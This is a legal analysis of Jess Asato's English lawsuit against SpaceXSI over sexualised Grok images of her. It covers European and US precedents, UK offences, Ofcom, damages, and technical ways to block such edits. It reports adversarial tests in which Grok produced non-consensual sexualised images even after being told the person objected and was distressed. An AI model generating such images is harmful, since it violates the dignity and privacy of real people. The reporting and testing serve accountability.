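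The court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data and was responsible for the design of the models and for what they memorised, while the users had typed only "simple prompts", according to its press statement, reproduced in English in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. Förster (2026), a German professor, explains in his lecture slides that the court treated OpenAI as the direct infringer because it controlled the copying, while the user merely triggered it. The court accepted that a user who provokes an infringing output can take over that control, but held that a simple prompt is not enough.

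The Munich case helps Asato more than the Getty case does in one respect. Someone who asks ChatGPT for song lyrics wants those lyrics, just as the user who asked Grok for Asato in a bikini wanted that image, whereas nobody wants a watermark. The Munich court held that such a request did not shift responsibility to the user. The prompt "Hey @grok put her in a bikini" is also about as simple as a prompt can be.

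SpaceXSI has a good answer to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It was central to the court's reasoning that ChatGPT's users did not supply the lyrics, which were already in OpenAI's models. Grok's users often supplied the photograph, and the idea of putting Asato in a bikini was theirs. An English judge would also be reading a German court's view of German copyright law, and OpenAI's case is still pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

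The European Court of Justice will soon rule on a related question. A Hungarian publisher sued Google because the company's Gemini chatbot had summarised a news article. On 3 November 2026 an adviser to the court concluded that Gemini's use of publishers' articles may breach copyright, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the adviser suggested Google could be liable for Gemini's responses.

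Not all academics side with the publisher. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that users should bear responsibility for output, and stresses that the prompt asked for a summary of one particular article. The same argument could apply to a request that named Asato. The adviser's opinion does not bind the European court, and the court's eventual judgment will not bind an English court.

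### The Amsterdam order against Grok

A Dutch ruling is much closer to the facts of Asato's case because it concerns the same chatbot, company and kind of picture. In its *Interim Judgement* (2026), dated 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court granted Offlimits an urgent order against xAI, X Corp. and XIUC. The claim about undressed images of real people relied on the EU's GDPR, from which the UK version derives. A separate claim about child abuse images relied on Dutch tort law. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) described the case as one of the first in which a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for its tools.

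The companies said that they too wanted to stop such images and that their January safeguards were working. Offlimits showed that on 9 March Grok still turned a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing, without checking whether he had agreed. Within days of that test, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed this. The companies replied that the version of Grok built into X had refused when they repeated the prompts. They also argued that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance, which the judge thought inconsistent with their claim that Grok could not produce child abuse images.

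The companies also argued that the user makes the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge held that this was not a defence to a request for a ban, because xAI controlled what Grok could do. That made xAI "the appropriate party to prevent" unlawful images, whether or not it shared liability for them with the users.

This reasoning only partly helps Asato. Her claim for damages depends on liability, which the Dutch judge left open. SpaceXSI might also cite the ruling, because the judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", a label that usually describes companies that carry other people's material. The decision was interim, made two weeks after a single hearing and without a full trial of the facts.

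Two other points from the Amsterdam ruling may carry more weight in London. The judge held, for the purposes of the interim order, that images that undress people without their consent breach the GDPR. The companies also did not dispute that making the video of the man meant processing his personal data. If SpaceXSI now argues that a picture of Asato contains no personal data, her lawyers can ask why its predecessor did not say so in Amsterdam.

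The Dutch order forbids xAI to generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. X Corp. and XIUC may not offer Grok on X while it breaks that rule, and they face penalties of the same size. If xAI found a reliable way to recognise Dutch residents, it could comply without protecting Asato. Offlimits (2026) claims that the ban works worldwide, because Grok does not check where a person lives. Its lawyer Karlijn Han made the same claim in Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). No appeal ruling seems to have appeared.

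### Section 230 and the American cases

In the United States, SpaceXSI could try to use its argument about prompts to claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act 1996. Under that section, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a man makes a fake nude picture at home and posts it on X, Section 230 usually protects X from a claim over the post, even if X ignores a complaint.

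The immunity does not cover material that the service itself helped to create, even in part, so whether it covers Grok's pictures depends on who created them. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Roommates.com, a site for people seeking flatmates, had no immunity for a questionnaire that made users state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, but was immune for what they wrote in an open comments box. The court distinguished a site that helps to create unlawful content from one that offers "neutral tools". That probably explains why xAI called Grok a "neutral tool" in its lawsuit against Terry Harwood.

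SpaceXSI could compare Grok's prompt box with Roommates.com's comments box, since users can type anything into either. But Roommates.com published what its users had written, whereas xAI's models make the picture from a user's request. It would be hard to argue that a user "provided" a video if he described only part of it.

English law has no immunity this broad. The nearest equivalent is the hosting exemption, which protected Facebook in Northern Ireland until it knew enough about the posts. In America a company could often ignore complaints like Asato's and keep its immunity, but in England whether the exemption applies may depend on such complaints. SpaceXSI therefore has to win its prompts argument in London under the ordinary rules on data controllers and misuse of private information.

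No American court seems to have decided yet whether xAI is liable for a picture that Grok made. Neither Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit nor the city of Baltimore's appears to have produced such a ruling. The reported rulings in a proposed class action in San José are procedural. Judge P. Casey Pitts rejected xAI's attempt to overturn an order that lets the four plaintiffs sue under pseudonyms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). xAI also asked him to pause the case and send it to Texas. This seems to be the lawsuit that a federal judge refused to transfer in September.

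The dispute over Texas shows the limits of relying on terms of service. xAI argued that three of the plaintiffs clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using X. Their lawyers replied that one of them opened his account in March 2009, under terms that did not bind him to later changes. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. She does not appear to have used X at all, and a contract with users can't bind someone who never signed up.

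US states have also sued since SpaceXSI filed its defence. Virginia and Oregon sued in November (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*), and New Mexico sued the companies and Musk personally on 1 December (Singh, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*).

One American ruling on a chatbot's output favours developers, though it supports SpaceXSI's argument about obvious fakes more than its argument about prompts. In May 2025 a Georgia state court dismissed a libel claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not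 proved fault or damage.

SpaceXSI would like an English judge to apply the same reasoning to the pictures of Asato. But Walters sued for libel, and under ZXC v Bloomberg the reasonable reader test used in libel does not apply to privacy claims. The false statement about Walters also reached one sceptical journalist in a private chat, whereas Asato alleges that Grok's account posted pictures of her for anyone to see.

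### The offence of supplying an image generator

British lawmakers have made both users and suppliers criminally liable. Section 66E covers users who create fake intimate images without consent, and requesting one is now also a crime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added an offence for suppliers. According to Slaughter and May, companies and their officers commit it if they make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something "for use as a generator" of such images. The offence carries up to three years in prison and covers conduct abroad, so an American company could commit it.

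The offence clearly covers an app that only "nudifies" people. Whether it also covers a general-purpose chatbot depends on what "for use as" means. If the phrase refers to the purpose for which the company supplied the product, SpaceXSI has a strong defence, because people use Grok for many other things and its rules forbid undressing real people. If the phrase covers any product that customers can use to nudify people, the offence might also catch ordinary photo-editing software, and a court would be reluctant to read a criminal law so broadly. When ministers described the planned offence in January, they spoke of tools designed to make these images, which supports the narrower reading.

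The word "adapt" might give a prosecutor a better argument. A company that changed a general image model so that it would undress people in photographs could count as having adapted it for that use, even if the model had many other functions. Asato alleges that xAI weakened its safety filters, but doing so is not obviously the same as adapting a product for a particular purpose. A prosecutor would want internal documents showing what the company meant to achieve.

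The new offence could not apply to the original supply of the tool that made the pictures of Asato, because it came into force on 29 June 2026, more than five months later. It could apply to what the company has supplied since then, but xAI had already announced restrictions on undressing real people, which would make it harder to prove that it was supplying Grok for that use. The offence also concerns intimate images, so it may not cover a tool that only puts people in bikinis.

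Each side can use the Act. SpaceXSI might say that Parliament would not have needed a new offence if existing law already made suppliers responsible. That argument seems weak, because Parliament often makes something a crime when it is already a civil wrong. Asato's lawyers can answer that Parliament saw no contradiction in holding both the user and the supplier responsible for the same kind of image. But their argument is limited too, since an offence aimed at people who supply a tool for making intimate images does not establish that every developer is responsible for every misuse of its product.

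The Act gives Asato no compensation. A criminal court can order an offender to compensate a victim, but only after a conviction, and nobody can be convicted for supplying a tool before that became a crime. A new criminal offence also lets victims sue only if Parliament provides for it or a court finds that Parliament intended it.

### The Online Safety Act and Ofcom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to remove such content quickly once they know about it. For X, those duties fall on XIUC, which operates the platform in Britain according to the Amsterdam District Court. Asato is suing SpaceXSI, so a breach of the Act by XIUC would not by itself show that SpaceXSI broke the law.

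Under the Act, content that a user makes with an automated tool counts as user-generated, so that the platform's duties cover it. SpaceXSI could cite this as a sign that Parliament sees a Grok picture as the user's work. But the definition is not meant to excuse the company that supplied the tool, and it does not affect the separate test for who controls personal data.

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, the day Asato publicly objected to the images of her. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks to people in Britain, prevented them from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and removed illegal content quickly. In early February Ofcom said it was still gathering evidence and that the case could take months. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

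Ofcom also explained in February why it was not investigating xAI over the standalone Grok service. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography, so a chatbot that makes a picture for one person may not be covered. If a user made the chloroform video in Grok's own app and then posted it on X, Ofcom could examine how X handled the post but perhaps not how Grok made the video, which is the main subject of Asato's lawsuit.

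An Ofcom decision against X might still help Asato. It could establish when X received complaints and how it dealt with them, and her lawyers could ask the company to disclose the documents behind the decision. But the High Court would have to make its own findings, and any fine would go to the Treasury.

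## What the court could order, and whether it could work

Unlike Ofcom, the High Court can award Asato money and order SpaceXSI to change Grok. JURIST reports that she is seeking a declaration that the company acted unlawfully, compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, and damages, including aggravated damages. She also wants a compliance order requiring the company to delete every copy of the images and stop Grok from generating pictures of her or training on her data. Tech Times UK reported that the court had not made that order as of late October.

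### A declaration

A declaration is a formal ruling on the parties' legal rights. A court can make one without ordering anything else, but usually does so only if there is a real dispute and the ruling would have some practical use. Asato could satisfy both conditions, since the parties disagree about who controlled her data and other people are waiting to bring similar claims.

A general declaration that the company acted unlawfully would be too broad if Asato won on the chloroform video but lost on the swastika. The judge would need to specify which pictures were unlawful and which of the company's acts made them so. SpaceXSI could object that the judge would explain this in the written judgment anyway, and judges sometimes refuse declarations for that reason.

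### How much money she might get

If Asato proves misuse of private information, a court can compensate her for distress and for losing control of the information. The Court of Appeal approved awards for loss of control in the 2015 phone-hacking case Gulati v MGN. To get compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, she must show that a breach of the regulation caused her damage. Damage includes distress under section 168 of the Data Protection Act 2018, so she need not have lost money. She probably could not recover for loss of control alone under Article 82, because the Supreme Court refused such damages under the previous Act in Lloyd v Google. She also could not be compensated twice for the same distress.

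English courts do not seem to have set damages for a sexual deepfake yet. The closest case is probably FGX v Gaunt (2023), in which a man secretly filmed a woman naked in the bathroom and put the images on a pornographic website. She developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and the High Court awarded her about £97,000, of which £60,000 was for her suffering and the rest for financial losses such as treatment. In 2008 Max Mosley, then head of world motorsport's governing body, won £60,000 (roughly £100,000 today) after a newspaper published a secretly filmed video of him at a sex party. In 2020 Alex Reid won £25,000, the maximum he had claimed, after his ex-wife Katie Price showed people intimate images of him.

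All three cases involved real bodies and real events, and nothing published so far suggests that Asato has a psychiatric injury. But far more people may have seen the pictures of her than saw Price's. If she won over the video, an award between £15,000 and £50,000 seems realistic. If she won only over a bikini picture, it could be a few thousand pounds. Naomi Campbell got £3,500, and the High Court awarded six people between £2,500 and £12,500 each after the Home Office accidentally published asylum seekers' details online.

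Much larger awards exist, but they are poor comparisons. The highest in Gulati was £260,250, for years of phone hacking and many newspaper articles. Cliff Richard won £210,000 from the BBC in 2018 after it broadcast a police search of his home.

His award included £20,000 in aggravated damages, which compensate for extra distress caused by the defendant's conduct, in this case the BBC's decision to enter its coverage for a "scoop of the year" prize. Asato's best argument for aggravated damages is that X rejected her complaints for weeks while the pictures stayed public. SpaceXSI could reply that a different company handled those complaints. Defending the claim would not in itself justify aggravated damages, but cross-examining her in a humiliating way might.

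Even £50,000 would be trivial to SpaceX, and probably less than either side's legal costs. The number of claimants could change that. Computer Weekly reported that when Asato filed her claim, she asked anyone in Britain whose image Grok had misused to come forward. A thousand successful claims at £10,000 each would total £10 million, excluding legal costs.

### Deleting every copy

SpaceXSI can delete files on its own systems, including any in users' Grok histories or its training data, but not pictures that people have saved to their phones. A deletion order would not bind XIUC, which runs X in Europe, unless Asato also brought XIUC into the case. The judge would presumably order deletion only of the pictures for which Asato's claim succeeded.

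SpaceXSI's records of the video may be the best evidence of what Grok added to it, so Asato needs the company to preserve them until the case is over and only then delete them.

Deletion also doesn't prevent somebody from reposting a saved copy. Platforms look for such copies with a hash, a code calculated from the picture, which they can keep after deleting the picture. According to Lawfare, X has joined StopNCII, a scheme in which people create hashes of intimate images of themselves and participating companies agree to block matches. The scheme might accept the chloroform video, but the quintuplets picture is not an intimate image. Hash matching also only finds known pictures and close copies of them, so it would miss a new picture of Asato generated by Grok.

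### The conditions for a compliance order

Under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, if the court is satisfied that Asato's data protection rights have been infringed, it may order a controller, or a processor acting for that controller, to take or avoid specified steps. The order must be for the purpose of securing compliance with data protection law, and the judge can refuse to make one even after finding a breach.

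The section covers processors, so the court could still make an order against SpaceXSI even if the company showed that it was only carrying out users' instructions. But if a user made a picture purely for himself and the UK GDPR did not apply to him, there might be no infringement for the court to correct.

If Asato won her privacy claim but lost her data protection claim, she could not get an order under section 167. She could ask for an ordinary injunction instead, but would have to show a real risk that the company would misuse her private information again.

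Asato's solicitor, Ravi Naik, has described the order as something of a last resort. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, he said the remedy includes an order to bring the systems into compliance "if xAI refuses to do so". SpaceXSI could therefore offer the court an undertaking, a formal promise to keep specified protections in place. Breaking an undertaking is contempt of court, as is breaking an order. If the company is as confident in its safeguards as it told the press in November, it would lose little by offering one.

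### How SpaceXSI might resist it

Claims Journal reports only that SpaceXSI says Asato is not entitled to the order, so it is not publicly known whether the company has pleaded any of the three objections below.

The first is vagueness. Section 167 refers to "steps specified in the order", but "effective and permanent technical measures" describes a result and leaves the company to work out the steps. English judges dislike such wording because a company that breaches an order can be fined for contempt, and its directors can go to prison. Slaughter and May's early description of Asato's claim was vaguer still, referring to an order to "cease all further illegality". She can fix this by listing steps, such as making Grok refuse to put her in underwear or swimwear. Her lawyers would need to know more about how Grok works to write a good list, so the order may depend on what SpaceXSI discloses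 before trial.

SpaceXSI might also argue that perfect prevention is impossible, as the companies did in Amsterdam. That is true, and a judge should not order a company to guarantee something it can't achieve. But Asato could accept an order to take reasonable steps and test them regularly. Section 167 allows the court to set a period for each step, so the order need not be permanent. The judge could also let either side ask for changes later.

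The third possible objection is that the company has already fixed the problem. That depends on how well its restrictions have worked.

### The January restrictions and the tests

The first restriction, the paywall of 8 January, cut the number of images from Grok's X account significantly, The New York Times (2026) reported.

X announced the more important changes on 14 January. According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for all users. It also said it would block users from generating such images through that account or "in Grok in X", but only in places "where it's illegal".

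It is unclear what the second promise meant for Britain. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* (2026) reports that the offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image took effect on 6 February, more than three weeks after the announcement. Even then, the offence probably did not cover images of someone in an ordinary bikini. A company that read "where it's illegal" literally could have left such images available to British users.

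The promises also did not mention Grok's separate app and website. A day later, both could still produce photorealistic nude images of real people, including in the UK, according to a Futurism timeline (2026) that cites Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge.

Reuters then ran the most detailed published test, which The Independent reported in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in Britain and the United States, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories about the people shown, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

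| Reuters test | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. One reporter in London told Grok that a male colleague was shy and would not want to be seen in a bikini, and Grok made the picture anyway. It kept making sexualised pictures after the reporter said the man had seen them and was crying.

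The lower rate in the second round is weak evidence of improvement, because samples this small could differ that much by chance. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. When Grok produced no sexualised picture, the reason was often something other than a refusal, such as a generic error. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

It helps SpaceXSI that Grok's public account, the part of Grok Asato complains about most, was no longer producing sexualised pictures in the large numbers it had before. It also helps that the reporters chose their requests to find failures, so 82 per cent is not the failure rate for ordinary users.

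But the reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every one. That is good evidence for Asato's Article 25 complaint about Grok's design. It also weakens the argument that prevention is impossible, at least for plain requests from users who say the person has not agreed.

Later findings are less detailed. Computer Weekly reported that Offlimits got Grok to produce a video of a man undressing in March, and that NBC reported in April that people were still using Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. X told NBC that it prohibited users from "using our tools to undress real people", which does not show how well it enforces that rule. In June, journalists found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The company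 removed the images after the journalists asked about them. Users may have made them before xAI introduced later safeguards, so their presence online does not show that Grok could still produce such images in June.

In November SpaceXSI said it now checks every prompt and every result. No one seems to have published an independent test of those checks. The evidence from January will be old by the time of a trial, and the judge will want to know what Grok does at that point. Asato could ask for a new test using her own photograph, which none of the published tests used.

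### How to stop Grok from depicting one person

The simplest measure is to block image requests that contain the name "Jess Asato", or only the sexual ones. This is easy to do, but it would miss misspellings and descriptions such as "the MP for Lowestoft" unless the company added those too. It would also miss the typical January request, in which a user replied to a photograph with "put her in a bikini" and didn't give a name.

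The company could catch those requests with a face recognition model, which turns a photograph of Asato into a list of numbers, called a template, that represents her features. When a user supplied a picture, the software would make a template of each face in it and measure how close it was to hers. The company would have to decide how close a match must be for Grok to refuse the edit. Accepting looser matches would catch her in more blurred or sideways photographs, but it would also block more pictures of women who look like her.

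Suppose the software wrongly matched one face in 100,000 to Asato. Grok's account was posting half a million images a day in early January. If each showed one face, the software would wrongly block about five a day, which is tolerable for one MP. But if the company protected 10,000 people this way, and the errors were independent, nearly one picture in ten would wrongly match at least one of them. The company could reduce the problem by running the match only when a request or result looked sexual.

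The match requires a biometric template of Asato's face. Article 9 of the UK GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive when a company uses it to identify someone. Asato could give explicit consent for her own template, though it would be strange if she had to give a permanent record of her face to the company she sued for misusing her face.

Getting everyone else's consent is a bigger problem, because the software has to make a template of each stranger's face before it can tell that the stranger is not Asato. In 2019 the High Court held that facial recognition cameras used by South Wales Police processed the biometric data of passers-by, even though the police deleted it almost immediately when there was no match. SpaceXSI could therefore argue that Asato's order would make it process other people's sensitive data. It might be able to rely on an exception for preventing unlawful acts, but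 it would have to show that the matching was necessary.

Refusing all sexualised edits of real people would avoid most of this. Grok would need to detect that a photograph showed a real person, but not identify them. The refusals would protect Asato along with everyone else, and Reuters' test of rival chatbots suggests that they are practical for plain requests. They would also annoy people with innocent reasons, such as a swimwear shop or someone editing his own holiday photograph. They would not stop the swastika or quintuplets pictures, which are not sexual, but that gap matters little if, as seems likely, Asato would lose over those pictures anyway.

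SpaceXSI could object that Asato has no right to an order protecting the whole public. Section 167 applies only if her own rights were infringed, but it then refers to securing compliance with data protection law in general. A judge could reasonably decide that a general block was the least intrusive way to protect her, or that the order should cover only her own data.

All these checks can happen before Grok makes anything. Checking the finished picture as well can catch details that the user never requested. If Asato is right that Grok added the lifted skirt to the video, a filter that checked only the user's request would have missed it, but one that checked the video might have caught it. If the original photograph showed someone clothed, the software could also compare it with the result and detect that clothes had been removed. But a bikini picture looks the same whether or not the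 woman agreed to it, and a filter trained to find nudity could pass a video that implies an assault but contains no nudity. To find every picture of Asato, an output check would again need her template.

Removing Asato from the trained model would probably help least, even though it sounds more thorough. The company could train a new model without any pictures of her, but that would be very expensive and would require finding them all, including ones without her name. It would be cheaper to adjust the existing model so that her name no longer produced her face, but this method, called unlearning, can leave traces of what the model learned or damage its pictures of other people.

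Neither method helps when a user supplies her photograph. An image-editing model doesn't need to have learned what Asato looks like, because it takes her features from the photograph and combines them with what it has learned about bodies, clothes and lighting from millions of pictures of other people. So the order against training on her data might vindicate her rights over that data, but it would not have prevented someone from making a picture by replying to her photograph.

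Determined users find ways past every kind of safeguard, and a sensible order would allow for that. By refusing sexualised edits of real people and checking the images Grok produces, the company would address most of what Asato fears without storing anyone's face.

### Reaching a company in the United States

The UK GDPR can apply to a company with no office in Britain if it processes personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the UK or monitoring their behaviour. xAI offered Grok to British users and named itself in its privacy policy as the controller for people in the UK. The ICO opened its investigation into X.AI LLC directly, which suggests the regulator thinks the law applies to the company.

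The UK GDPR would be harder to apply if the user were outside Britain. If an American asked Grok for a picture of Asato, SpaceXSI could argue that the processing related to a service for an American. Asato could cite a 2025 Upper Tribunal ruling on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet and sold access to foreign police forces. The tribunal held that the UK GDPR could apply to Clearview even though it had no British customers. But that ruling depended on monitoring people's behaviour, and editing one photograph is not obviously monitoring.

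SpaceXSI has probably accepted that the High Court can decide the claim. Claims Journal mentions no challenge to jurisdiction by the company, and a defendant who wants to make one must normally do so before filing a full defence. English courts have accepted privacy claims against American technology companies since at least Vidal-Hall v Google (2015), in which the Court of Appeal let three people sue Google over tracking on Apple's Safari browser.

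That would help Asato if she won and SpaceXSI refused to pay. Britain and the United States have no treaty in force for enforcing each other's court judgments, so she would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment under state law. California and Texas both have statutes for recognising foreign judgments for money, and a defendant who took part in the foreign case has trouble arguing that the foreign court had no power over it.

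SpaceXSI would have a better argument under the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to limit the use of foreign libel judgments against American speakers. The Act's definition of defamation includes similar claims over speech that showed someone in a false light or caused emotional distress. If the Act covered Asato's claim, an American court could enforce the judgment only if English law had protected speech as well as American law does, or if she would have won in America too. Asato could reply that she sued over her privacy and her data and never alleged that anyone believed the pictures. SpaceXSI's own argument that the pictures are obvious fictions would support that reply.

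The compliance order would be harder to enforce than the damages. The state statutes cover only money, so an American judge would not have to enforce the order, but could choose to out of respect for the English court. A federal judge in California blocked US enforcement of a Canadian order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, even though the Supreme Court of Canada had upheld it in 2017. The judge found that the order conflicted with Section 230, the American immunity for online services. Section 230 may not protect pictures that Grok itself makes, but SpaceXSI would certainly argue that it does.

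Asato might be able to enforce an order without going to an American court. If SpaceXSI disobeyed, the High Court could fine it for contempt and seize any assets it had in England, such as money that British customers owed it. The court could not simply take the property of other SpaceX companies, which are legally separate. But the group sells Starlink connections and Grok subscriptions in Britain, so it has commercial reasons to obey an order to pay a few tens of thousands of pounds and add a filter.

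A more likely problem is that SpaceXSI would obey the order only in Britain. In January it promised to block some images by location. If it protected Asato only from users in the UK, somebody in another country could still ask Grok for a picture of her, and her constituents could see it on X. A judge can order a company that is a party to the case to act worldwide, but Asato would have to persuade the judge that protecting her in Britain requires controlling what Grok does for users abroad.
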